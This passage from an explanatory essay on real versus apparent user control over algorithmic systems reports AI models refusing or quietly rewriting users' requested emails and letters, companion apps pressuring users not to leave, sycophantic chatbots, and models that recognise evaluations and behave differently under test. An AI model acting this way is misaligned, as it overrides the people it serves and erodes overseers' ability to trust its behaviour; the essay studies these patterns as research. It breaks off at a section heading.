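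A ranking formula can do this without any term for anger. Suppose that it gives a predicted like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a press on "not interested" −20. With invented probabilities for two posts about a new bus lane, the scores would be:

| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.13 |

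The angry post ranks higher, although fewer people like it and five times as many reject it. Supporters and opponents both reply to it, and the formula counts every reply in its favour.

People who post then respond to the attention they get. William Brady and colleagues (2021) followed more than seven thousand Twitter users and found that those who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it afterwards. Calls for a boycott, attacks on a minister and denunciations of the platform itself can all spread in this way. The result may look like a lively opposition, and a ruler might find it useful for the same reasons that rulers sometimes permit dissent. But it can arise without a ruler or a plan, because the ranking would promote posts on any subject that people argued about as much.

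Posts that display resistance can therefore rank highly whether or not they change anything. People who spend an evening attacking the bus lane online may feel they have taken part in politics, while the council goes ahead with it anyway. A system optimised for stability could instead rank the angry post lower, because it might lead people to protest in the street.

Milli and colleagues found that the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel more of every emotion, including happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected the algorithm to favour tweets that leave people happy and not angry, because platforms test algorithms for whether users come back. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one, so the anger apparently didn't drive away enough people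 to cancel the gain.

Twitter had published which kinds of engagement its ranking predicted, so this is evidence about an incentive as well as a behaviour. It isn't evidence that anyone intended to make people angry.

The researchers also re-sorted the tweets by how much each participant said they valued them. This reduced anger and hostility but may have left people with more tweets they already agreed with. Asking people what they want gives them more say over their feeds but won't necessarily expose them to their opponents' better arguments.

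### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Most of these platforms avoid pressing users openly, but companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, are often less restrained. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the character answered the goodbye with emotional pressure. It might make the user feel guilty, hint at a secret it was about to share, or describe itself grabbing the user's arm. One app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, did none of this, so the technology does not make such replies inevitable.

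The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a plain farewell. The absolute increase was less dramatic, because people who have said goodbye normally write almost nothing more. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and to anger of the kind reactance predicts, not to enjoyment.

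A user who angrily writes back "I said I have to go" has sent another message, and an app that counts messages will record her protest as engagement. A system with an engagement goal can therefore gain slightly by provoking resistance, even to itself.

In the last experiment, the manipulative replies also made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Coercive or needy language was the most damaging. A company that tracked just the length of sessions would see only the gain. But the researchers measured whether people intended to leave, and people who say they will delete an app don't always do so.

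*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about AI systems that resisted their users. One came from someone who had decided to delete their AI companions but put it off after the companions cried and begged. In role-playing apps, some systems wrote the user's own character as staying or consenting after the user had chosen the opposite. These reports show that such behaviour happens but not how often, because people are more likely to post about a system that resisted their choice than about one that accepted it.

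The farewell study is good evidence of the behaviour and of an incentive for it, at least in apps whose objective counts messages or minutes. It doesn't establish that the apps learned the behaviour from that incentive. Developers may have written instructions to keep users talking, or the underlying language models may be imitating clingy romantic partners in fiction.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

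According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also saw signs that memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

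Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The OpenAI case is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage harmful plans. It is evidence of an incentive and of behaviour that matches it. Because several changes were released together, it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone produced the flattery. It is also OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which outsiders can't check against the training data. If that account is right, nobody intended the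 result.

A sycophantic chatbot leaves all of a user's options open. If she asks whether to quit her job and the chatbot calls her plan brilliant, she can still stay, but she decides after hearing that praise. Her apparent autonomy is intact and may even increase, because the chatbot keeps telling her that her judgement is excellent.

Some people also grew attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, after releasing GPT-5, so many users objected that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Unlike pressing a placebo button, their objections had an effect, but the company could have lost their subscriptions.

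### When users approve of losing control

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, measured how often conversations with an assistant put a user's own judgement at risk. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for those that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. Other AI models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats.

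Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, followed by risks to value judgements in about one in 2,100 and to actions in about one in 6,000. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. With millions of conversations a day, even rates this low would affect many people.

In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that others were persecuting him, declared that a partner was toxic, or wrote a complete message to a partner that the user seemed to send word for word. Users often asked for this, wanting to know what to do or say, and they rarely pushed back on the answers. The assistant was making a choice that the user had handed over rather than overriding one.

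Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm than to others. Where there were signs that users had acted on the advice and that it wasn't really their own choice, approval fell below the usual level, and some expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

A system trained on such ratings would therefore have an incentive to take over people's judgement in at least some conversations. This doesn't show that Claude had learned to do so. Many of the users may simply have been grateful for an answer, and the study could not observe what happened after the conversations. The classification also depends on another AI model's assessment of what a person authentically values, which even a friend would find hard to judge.

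### Keeping the final decision

A common safeguard is to let an assistant draft but leave the final decision to the user. Yang tested how much control this gives users, first with six models and then with 360 people.

In one test, each model spent ten turns helping a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 45, the model refused or withheld the email. In the other 36, it wrote an email announcing something else, such as a pause or a plan to go public later.

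The models obstructed the user in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15 of its runs, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote a different decision into 13 of its emails. In another scenario, about rehiring a colleague, the related model GPT-5.5 supplied every message the user requested. When Yang gave five of the models similar requests about that colleague with no earlier conversation, they complied every time. The earlier conversation seems to have led them to resist the new instruction, although the user never explained the change of mind, and a human assistant might well have asked about it too.

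Yang's experiment with people used a scripted assistant instead of a live model. Participants decided to invest in a fictional start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter promoting it. When another investor pulled out, they withdrew their money and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For some participants, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

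| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 53 of 60 | 0 | 7 |
| Substituted a suspension | 7 of 60 | 45 | 8 |

The whole letter was on the screen, and participants had to approve it before it went out. Anyone who objected that the letter should announce a cancellation immediately got a corrected version. So participants had effective control, but only if they noticed that they needed to use it. Most of those who received the altered letter gave the assistant ratings similar to those from participants whose assistant had done what they asked. They didn't feel that it was questioning their decision or trying to change their minds.

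When the assistant openly challenged the decision instead, participants noticed. Between 47 and 60 percent of them sent a letter, depending on how it objected, and every letter was a cancellation. Open resistance therefore stopped some people from acting but led no one to act on a different decision.

The participants probably didn't care much about the investment. Even when the assistant did exactly as they asked, 43 percent said at the end that they would rather suspend than cancel. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said they now wanted to suspend, while 11 still wanted to cancel. The 34 might have changed their minds before sending the letter, or read it afterwards and decided it was acceptable.

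The letter resembles the booking that a chatbot falsely confirmed in Williams and colleagues' training experiment, but it is harder to explain by an incentive, because Yang's models got no reward for continuing an investment or taking a company public. Perhaps their training had taught them to be consistent, or to protect users from hasty decisions. A system can therefore replace a person's decision while appearing to obey, even without an engagement goal.

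### Constant small choices at work

Ride-hailing drivers depend for their income on an algorithm that matches them with passengers, sets fares and tracks ratings. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, Lindsey Cameron (2024) asked why people work hard, and even willingly, in jobs with little security and little contact with a human manager. She drew on seven years of qualitative research on the industry, including time she spent working as a driver.

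Cameron argues that the ride-hailing system gives drivers a constant stream of small choices. A driver decides when to log on, whether to accept a ride, whether to follow a prompt to a busier area, and what rating to give a passenger. Each choice is narrow because the company has set the alternatives, but drivers make so many that they come to see themselves as skilled and in charge. Cameron calls the result choice-based consent. She builds on the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a Chicago factory in the 1970s and found that machine operators turned their production quotas into a game, and that playing it made them accept the rules.

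Some drivers mostly followed the algorithm's prompts, while others tried to outwit it, for example by changing the information they gave it. Cameron found that both tactics kept drivers engaged, because a driver who thinks she has beaten the algorithm also feels clever and keeps driving. Such tricks are a very small-scale form of permitted opposition, which the company can tolerate even if they cost it a few fares, as long as they help to keep drivers on the road.

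A ride-hailing driver's choices have real effects. If she declines a ride, somebody else takes it, and her evening goes differently. She has a lot of effective control over the next twenty minutes but almost no control over the fare formula, and a single measure of how much choice drivers have would miss this difference. Her choices also differ from a placebo button, which does nothing when pressed, because each of them works when she tests it.

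Cameron studied what drivers did and how they understood it. The findings show how a company benefits from offering many small choices, which is evidence of an incentive, but they do not show that any company or algorithm arranged the choices for this purpose. Flexible hours are also an advantage that many drivers want. Without a comparison group of drivers who had fewer choices, it is hard to separate the effect of the choices on drivers' willingness to work from the effect of needing the money.

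### Neglect or optimisation?

Unlike the other systems, companion apps often dropped the appearance of an easy choice. Users could still leave, but the apps pressed them to stay after they had said goodbye. This fits the toy model, in which open pressure is rewarded over a short horizon, because once a user says goodbye, another message may be all that is left to gain in that session. Feeds, assistants and work platforms need people to come back the next day, and they mostly left the outward signs of choice in place.

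That doesn't mean anyone optimised those signs. YouTube's controls could be weak because the company found that placebo buttons keep people watching, or because it built some buttons, moved on to other things and never checked them again.

Some evidence suggests that platforms hide feedback controls out of neglect. Mozilla's extension let users give feedback with one click instead of at least two, and volunteers who saw the new button gave roughly twice as much feedback as those who didn't, but watched no fewer videos. If an easy button doesn't reduce viewing, a platform gains nothing by hiding the controls in a menu. However, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because most versions of the button had little effect on recommendations and one had none. It doesn't show how an easy button that also worked well would affect viewing.

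An earlier usability audit for Mozilla by the design organisation Simply Secure found that YouTube directed users to pages, such as a settings page, that did not affect recommendations. This looks more like a programmer's oversight than a clever trick, since few people visit a settings page and fewer leave it feeling more in control.

Where controls fail could also help distinguish the two explanations. If a platform had optimised them for engagement, they should work for topics that earn little and fail for topics that hold people's attention. If the platform had merely neglected them, the failures should show no such pattern. Existing audits cover too few topics to tell which explanation is right. On TikTok, betting videos returned less often than cooking or fitness videos, but betting videos are also rarer there and subject to special rules.

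A third explanation seems the most likely for feeds, which is that the ranking optimises predicted engagement and overrides a press on "Not interested" when other signals outweigh it. On this account, users lose control as a side effect, and nobody intended to preserve the appearance of it. The GPT-4o update is a clearer case of optimisation because OpenAI itself identified the reward signal, although that signal rewarded approval rather than a feeling of control.

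Neglect and optimisation may also be connected. If a company keeps whichever versions of a feed have the best engagement figures, much as Krueger and colleagues' population-based training did with its learners, it can keep a version that happens to weaken a control. If nobody measures the control, nobody will find out why that version did better. The company could then have controls that fail where failure is profitable, even though no one had thought about them for years.

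## How to tell real control from its appearance

Asking people whether they control a system may not reveal whether they do, because a system that preserves only the appearance of choice also preserves the feeling of control they would report. Users of a working button and users of a placebo button could at first give identical answers. A better test is to change something, such as a user's choice or the system's behaviour, and measure what follows.

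### Why asking people is not enough

Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes (acquiescence bias). As a rough substitute, Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system, because influence is harder to hide from someone who can predict what the system will do. Few users of a ranked feed would score well, and its engineers might not either.

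Psychologists have also looked for signs of felt control that don't depend on what people say. Someone who presses a key and hears a tone tends to judge the two events as closer together in time than they were. Researchers widely use this effect, called intentional binding, to measure the sense of agency. Toida reviews evidence that it also occurs when a machine is the cause, and that giving people a choice can change how much agency they report without changing the binding. So the effect seems to depend at least partly on believing that one event caused the other. Measuring it doesn't help with a placebo button, because pressing the button does cause its light to come on.

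Toida also cites an experiment in which people made nearly identical movements but felt more agency when they were told afterwards that they had succeeded. A message such as "Thanks, you'll see fewer of these" might similarly make users feel more in control, whether or not the feed changes.

### Letting chance decide whose press counts

People have effective control to the extent that their choices change what happens, so the most direct test is to vary the choice. An auditor could recruit people who want fewer diet videos and toss a coin for each of them to decide whether to ask them to press "show me less of this" or not to press it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in everything else. It also stops the system from preparing for each person's choice, as Yudkowsky's helper did when it handed over $250 after forecasting the worker's earnings.

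One weakness is that people who know they haven't pressed may use the feed differently. A browser extension can solve this by letting every volunteer press but stopping half the volunteers' presses from reaching the platform, much as Mozilla did in its YouTube audit. Volunteers agree beforehand that their presses may be blocked, but don't know which group they are in. Blocked presses have no effect, so any control the blocked group reports is an illusion.

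Suppose 400 volunteers take part, 200 in each group. The auditor records the share of diet videos among 200 recommendations to each volunteer on day 3 and again on day 30. On day 3 the auditor also asks each volunteer how many percentage points the press took off that share. The results below are invented, and individual figures within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Press sent | Press blocked | Difference (95% interval) |
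|---|---|---|---|
| Diet videos on day 3 | 24% | 30% | 6 points (4 to 8) |
| Reduction that users report on day 3 | 15 points | 12 points | 3 points (1 to 5) |
| Diet videos on day 30 | 29% | 30% | 1 point (−1 to 3) |

The interval for day 3 comes from the standard error of the difference:

standard error = √(10²/200 + 10²/200) = 1 point

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 1, or about 4 to 8 points

The button works, but weakly. Users whose presses went through think it cut diet videos by 15 points, when it cut them by about 6. Users whose presses never arrived think it cut them by 12, so most of the control people report doesn't depend on whether the platform received the press.

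The calculation treats each user, not each video, as one observation because one person's recommendations resemble each other. The 400 users saw 80,000 videos on day 3. An auditor who treated these videos as independent would get an interval of about 5.4 to 6.6 points, less than a third as wide. That interval would be too narrow, and a handful of users with unusual feeds could produce a result that looks precise.

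Small audits can also make a working button look like a placebo. With 20 volunteers in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.2 to 12.2 points. If an auditor reported only that the effect was "not significant", readers might think the button did nothing.

### Measuring again a month later

By day 30 the difference has shrunk to 1 point. Its interval includes zero, but also 3 points, half of the original effect. To test whether the effect faded, the auditor can calculate how much each user's share changed between the two dates and compare the groups. The effect fell by 5 points. If users' shares on the two days have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for this fall is about 3 to 7 points, which is good evidence of fading.

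This still doesn't show why the effect faded. The platform may discard old presses, or users may have watched the diet videos that slipped through. A second test on day 30 would help. Among users whose first press went through, the extension would let another press through for a randomly chosen half and block it for the rest. If the new press again removes about 6 points, people can keep their control by pressing once a month. If it removes nothing, the feed has stopped responding to the button.

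Measurements taken much later can reveal effects that nobody was looking for. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended, which an evaluation that stopped with the campaign would have missed.

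The same kind of learning can distort an audit, because presses from one group may train a model that also chooses videos for the blocked group. If both groups then see fewer diet videos, the comparison will understate the presses' effect. This problem, which statisticians call interference, probably matters little when a few hundred volunteers use a platform with millions of users, but a large audit would have to account for it.

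This kind of audit would still miss the influence of someone like Rousseau's tutor, who shaped what his pupil wanted. To detect it, an outsider would have to change what the tutor does and see whether the pupil's wishes change too.

### Changing the system and watching the people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. It compares each user's data, *z(u)*, with what that data would have been if the company had taken some other action *f*:

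P = the largest value, over all actions *f*, of the average over users *u* of E[distance between *z(u)* and *z_f(u)*]

E is the expected value, used because people's behaviour is partly random. An investigator has to decide what counts as data, which actions to consider, and how to measure distance.

For example, let *z* be the minutes a day a person spends on diet videos. If one change to the ranking would shift *z* by an average of 2 minutes per user and another by 9, performative power is at least 9. The distance ignores direction, so a change that added 9 minutes for half of the users and subtracted 9 for the rest would also count as 9, although the average viewing time would stay the same.

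Performative power is defined as the largest effect over all the company's possible actions, so testing any one action gives a lower bound on it. The investigator doesn't need to know the company's objective or how its algorithm works. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the company measures its losses, performative power limits how much the company can gain from steering people instead of predicting them, and a company with no performative power can do no better than learn from people as they are. Measuring performative power therefore gives outsiders some idea of how strong the incentive to steer could be.

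In their economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power. The ability to personalise increases that power and outside options reduce it, so two companies offering perfect substitutes have none. This fits the toy model of the three feeds, where open steering worked best when users could not leave.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea in a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It never added anything, and it kept the same arrangement if the person repeated the search. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 people, nearly all on Google.

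Google's top result normally got 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 percent, and when the extension moved it down two, it lost more than half of its clicks. On pages with advertisements and shopping boxes, the same result moved down one place got 66 percent fewer clicks than it did in first place on a page without them.

Participants in this experiment could click on any result. Their preferences mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top of the page than other results did there. But whichever result came first usually got the most clicks, so a search engine could redirect much of its traffic while every user felt, correctly, that she had chosen the link herself.

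The experiment has limits as a test of control over people. Participants were trusted contacts of the researchers, who randomly assigned searches, rather than people, to groups. This assumes that one rearranged page doesn't affect how someone searches later, which is plausible for a single swap but leaves out slow effects such as losing trust in the search engine or forming a habit. Larger changes are also hard to test. During its case against Google's shopping service, the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

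An algorithm's effects can also persist after it is switched off. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which X's feed algorithm made users' opinions more conservative, and the shift remained after the researchers switched the algorithm off. An auditor who only compared users' opinions before and after a switch-off could conclude that the feed had never influenced them.

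### What organised users can change

A test on individuals could show almost no control over a model that an organised group could easily influence, just as one voter almost never changes the result of an election that all the voters decide together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group has to be.

Suppose that freelancers on a job platform want its model to tag them as skilled programmers. A fraction α of all freelancers put an unusual mark in their résumés, such as a rare character, and make sure that these résumés carry the tag when the platform trains its model. When the trained model sees the mark, it predicts whichever tag was most common among marked résumés. If hardly anyone else uses the mark, the group decides which tag that is. Let ξ be the share of ordinary résumés that contain the mark already.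 The probability S that the model gives the desired tag to someone who uses the mark is then at least:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

If one ordinary résumé in a thousand has the mark, a group of 1 percent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, but the formula guarantees a group of 0.1 percent almost no success. If the mark occurs in only one résumé in 100,000, the smaller group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. So a small group can make up for its size by choosing a rarer mark. This version of the formula, from *Performative Prediction* (2023), assumes that the platform trains the best possible classifier; a worse one is harder to influence.

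Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag ten skills in information technology. A group could achieve almost complete success by changing fewer than a hundred résumés and their tags. When it could change only the résumés, it needed a few hundred.

A group can change a model's predictions without changing its members' outcomes. *Performative Prediction* adds a term β for the value of a favourable prediction, and shows that the group's gain is at least S × β, where S is its success rate. If promotion by the platform brings a freelancer £20 a week and the group succeeds 90 percent of the time, each member gains at least £18. If clients ignore the tags, β is zero, and even complete control over the tags gains the group nothing. An auditor should therefore measure members' incomes or what appears in their feeds, as well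 as what the model predicts.

The approach also applies to recommender systems. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists so that a music service will recommend particular songs. Changing one playlist has little impact, but many coordinated changes can steer the recommendations while leaving other users' recommendations largely the same. The study leaves an app for organising real listeners to future work.

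A failure is harder to interpret, because a campaign can fail even if the platform does nothing to stop it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time alone could fall to nearly 25 percent when another group was acting on the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that each group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. If a campaign did much worse than its bound, one of the assumptions behind the bound must have been wrong, possibly because the platform was filtering out the group's data.

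A successful campaign can also be misleading, because the platform may have no stake in which obscure song it recommends. A stronger test would run two similar campaigns, one for a change that doesn't affect the platform's interests and one for a change that reduces viewing time. If the first worked and the second failed, organised users would have control only within limits the platform had set.

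### Giving tests to language models

Feeds are hard to test before release because their effects depend on millions of users. Chatbots are easier to test because anyone can send one a message and grade the reply. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they expected to support human agency. One language model wrote 500 messages for each behaviour, and another marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults.

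| Behaviour | A good reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out the false claim in a passage | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
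| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the information that is missing | 24.2% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but were the worst at leaving unusual values alone. Newer models weren't always better: Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. But on clarifying questions, the newest models scored 62 to 81 percent and many older ones scored under 10 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

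Marking is partly a matter of opinion. The main marking model's scores agreed moderately well with the average of several human judges' scores, and better than individual judges' scores agreed with one another. Some users would also dispute the marking scheme, since an experienced user may prefer getting a quick answer over being asked a clarifying question.

The tests' main limitation in telling real control from its appearance is that each consists of one message and one reply. An assistant that asks a good question and then ignores the answer would score as well as one that uses it. The assistants of Yang's simulated founder mostly failed to write the email she asked for, but she would have seen nothing wrong in the first turn. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend longer conversations for future work and warn developers against using the scores as a target.

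Benchmarks for manipulation have similar problems. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, sends chatbots 660 prompts meant to elicit manipulative design patterns, such as flattery or attempts to keep users talking. About half of the replies contained them. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether these replies influence anyone, and replies that look harmless may also influence people.

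Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people across nine studies. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same goal but was given no tactics and told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants rated their beliefs before and after, then decided whether to act on them, in some cases with money.

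The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. A developer could therefore train a model to use fewer recognisable tactics without reducing its influence. The results also differed by country and topic, so a model that seems safe when discussing finance in Britain might not be safe when discussing health in India. Success in these studies also includes persuasion by honest arguments.

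A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Good results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model is faking.

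Sturgeon and colleagues found a milder form of this sensitivity in one Claude model, which asked clarifying questions much less often when they added almost anything to the message, such as a word limit. So a benchmark score may depend on wording that no real user would choose.

These objections apply less to tests run during ordinary use. A button press sent from a volunteer's browser looks much like any other press to the feed that receives it. Chatbot companies could run similar experiments by changing a small part of the assistant's behaviour for random users and tracking what those users decide, although this would require consent and great care with vulnerable people.

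### Finding dissenters who do not exist

If a system stages opposition, investigators can look for critics who are not who they claim to be. Some methods examine individual accounts, using clues such as how often they post. Others look for groups of accounts that act together, and a third kind tries to recognise text written by a language model.

Even an accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 critical accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real accounts. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real critics, so only about 15 percent of the accounts it flags are fake. A government that published the list could discredit hundreds of real critics.

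Looking for coordination works better against traditional campaigns. David Schoch and colleagues (2022) studied covert political campaigns using Twitter's public archive of the accounts it had removed for running them. On average, 74 percent of the accounts in a campaign posted or shared the same messages at nearly the same time as others in it, which ordinary users hardly ever did. Twitter had already caught these campaigns, so the method may do worse on better-hidden ones. Real activists who ask supporters to share a post at noon can leave similar traces.

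Language models make this kind of coordination unnecessary, because every fake account can write something different. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They found them because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's refusal messages. Text detectors could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, which on average labelled 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. The detectors in both studies are now old, as are the language models whose text they were meant to identify.

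Investigators cannot rely on readers to notice, either. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, in some of which they posed as people with relevant personal experience.

None of these methods can identify permitted opposition. A critic whom a ruler leaves alone because he is useful has a real name, writes his own posts and may coordinate with nobody, so even a perfect detector would find nothing fake about him. The ruler's influence lies in what would happen if the critic became effective, and examining the critic's account can't reveal that. King and colleagues' study of Chinese censorship looked at which posts disappeared rather than who had written them.

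A platform could control how far real opposition spreads without censoring it. *Platform-Induced Coordination* models users who care about an issue and also want to act when others do. The platform decides who observes whom, and users can't see that network. Showing users more of the people most inclined to act increases collective action, and showing them more of the least inclined reduces it. In Kuran's example of ten people with different thresholds for protest, hiding the lone protester from the person with the next-lowest threshold would stop the revolt.

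Every post in such a feed could be sincere, and the platform would need no fake accounts. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any platform does this. To detect it, investigators would have to vary whose posts each user sees and measure how many people act, or get the platform's records of what it showed each user.

### What EU law lets outsiders demand

Most of these tests need the platform's cooperation or volunteers with browser extensions. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) give outsiders some further rights and set out what a regulator would have to prove.

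| Provision | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No AI systems that distort behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm must occur or be reasonably likely |
| DSA, Article 25 | No online interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | Online platforms only, and not practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers |
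| DSA, Article 27 | Plain terms explaining what mainly determines recommendations and how users can change it | Does not set a standard for how well the options work |
| DSA, Article 38 | At least one version of each recommender that does not profile users | Very large platforms and search engines only |
| DSA, Article 40 | Data for regulators and approved researchers | Very large platforms and search engines only |

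A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A randomised experiment is well suited to proving the second point. The European Commission also accepts in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback, so an investigator might not need to show that a manager ordered the manipulation.

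Harm is harder to show. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, so they have to measure smaller effects and treat them as a warning. Experiments will therefore tend to give strong evidence that a system changed people's decisions but weaker evidence of the harm the law requires. A placebo button under diet videos would probably not break Article 5(1)(a) unless it contributed to something like an eating disorder.

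Article 25 has no such threshold, so it fits the placebo button better. But it might not cover a chatbot's private conversations, because the DSA defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public.

Courts and regulators have begun to apply these rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed that did not rely on profiling, but the apps kept returning them to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice in place. These resets resemble the fading button, and anyone with a phone could verify them. It would be much harder to prove that a control's effect was slowly wearing off inside a ranking model.

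In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It found that the blue checkmark misled users about whether X had verified an account, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including autoplay and infinite scrolling, broke the DSA by being addictive. That finding concerned features that keep people watching, not whether the controls work as described.

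Article 40 could help answer that question. Since October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or mental health. This data can include the results of companies' own A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. Researchers might therefore learn what happened when a company reduced a button's effect or made it easier to find.

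Article 40 gives researchers no power to make a platform run a new experiment. If a company never tested whether its "show me less" button works, it has no results to hand over. Researchers could ask for records of who pressed the button and what those people saw afterwards, but people who press it differ from people who don't, and the records alone can't separate that difference from the effect of pressing it.

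## Objectives that reward human control

A company that wanted people to have real control over its feed could add a term for control to the feed's objective. The easiest measure to reward is how much control users report in a survey. But in the invented audit of the "show me less" button, users whose presses never reached the system reported four-fifths as much control as users whose presses did, so a feed rewarded for those reports could earn most of the reward with a button that does nothing. Researchers have proposed several objectives that don't depend on how much control people think they have.

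### Removing the reward for changing people

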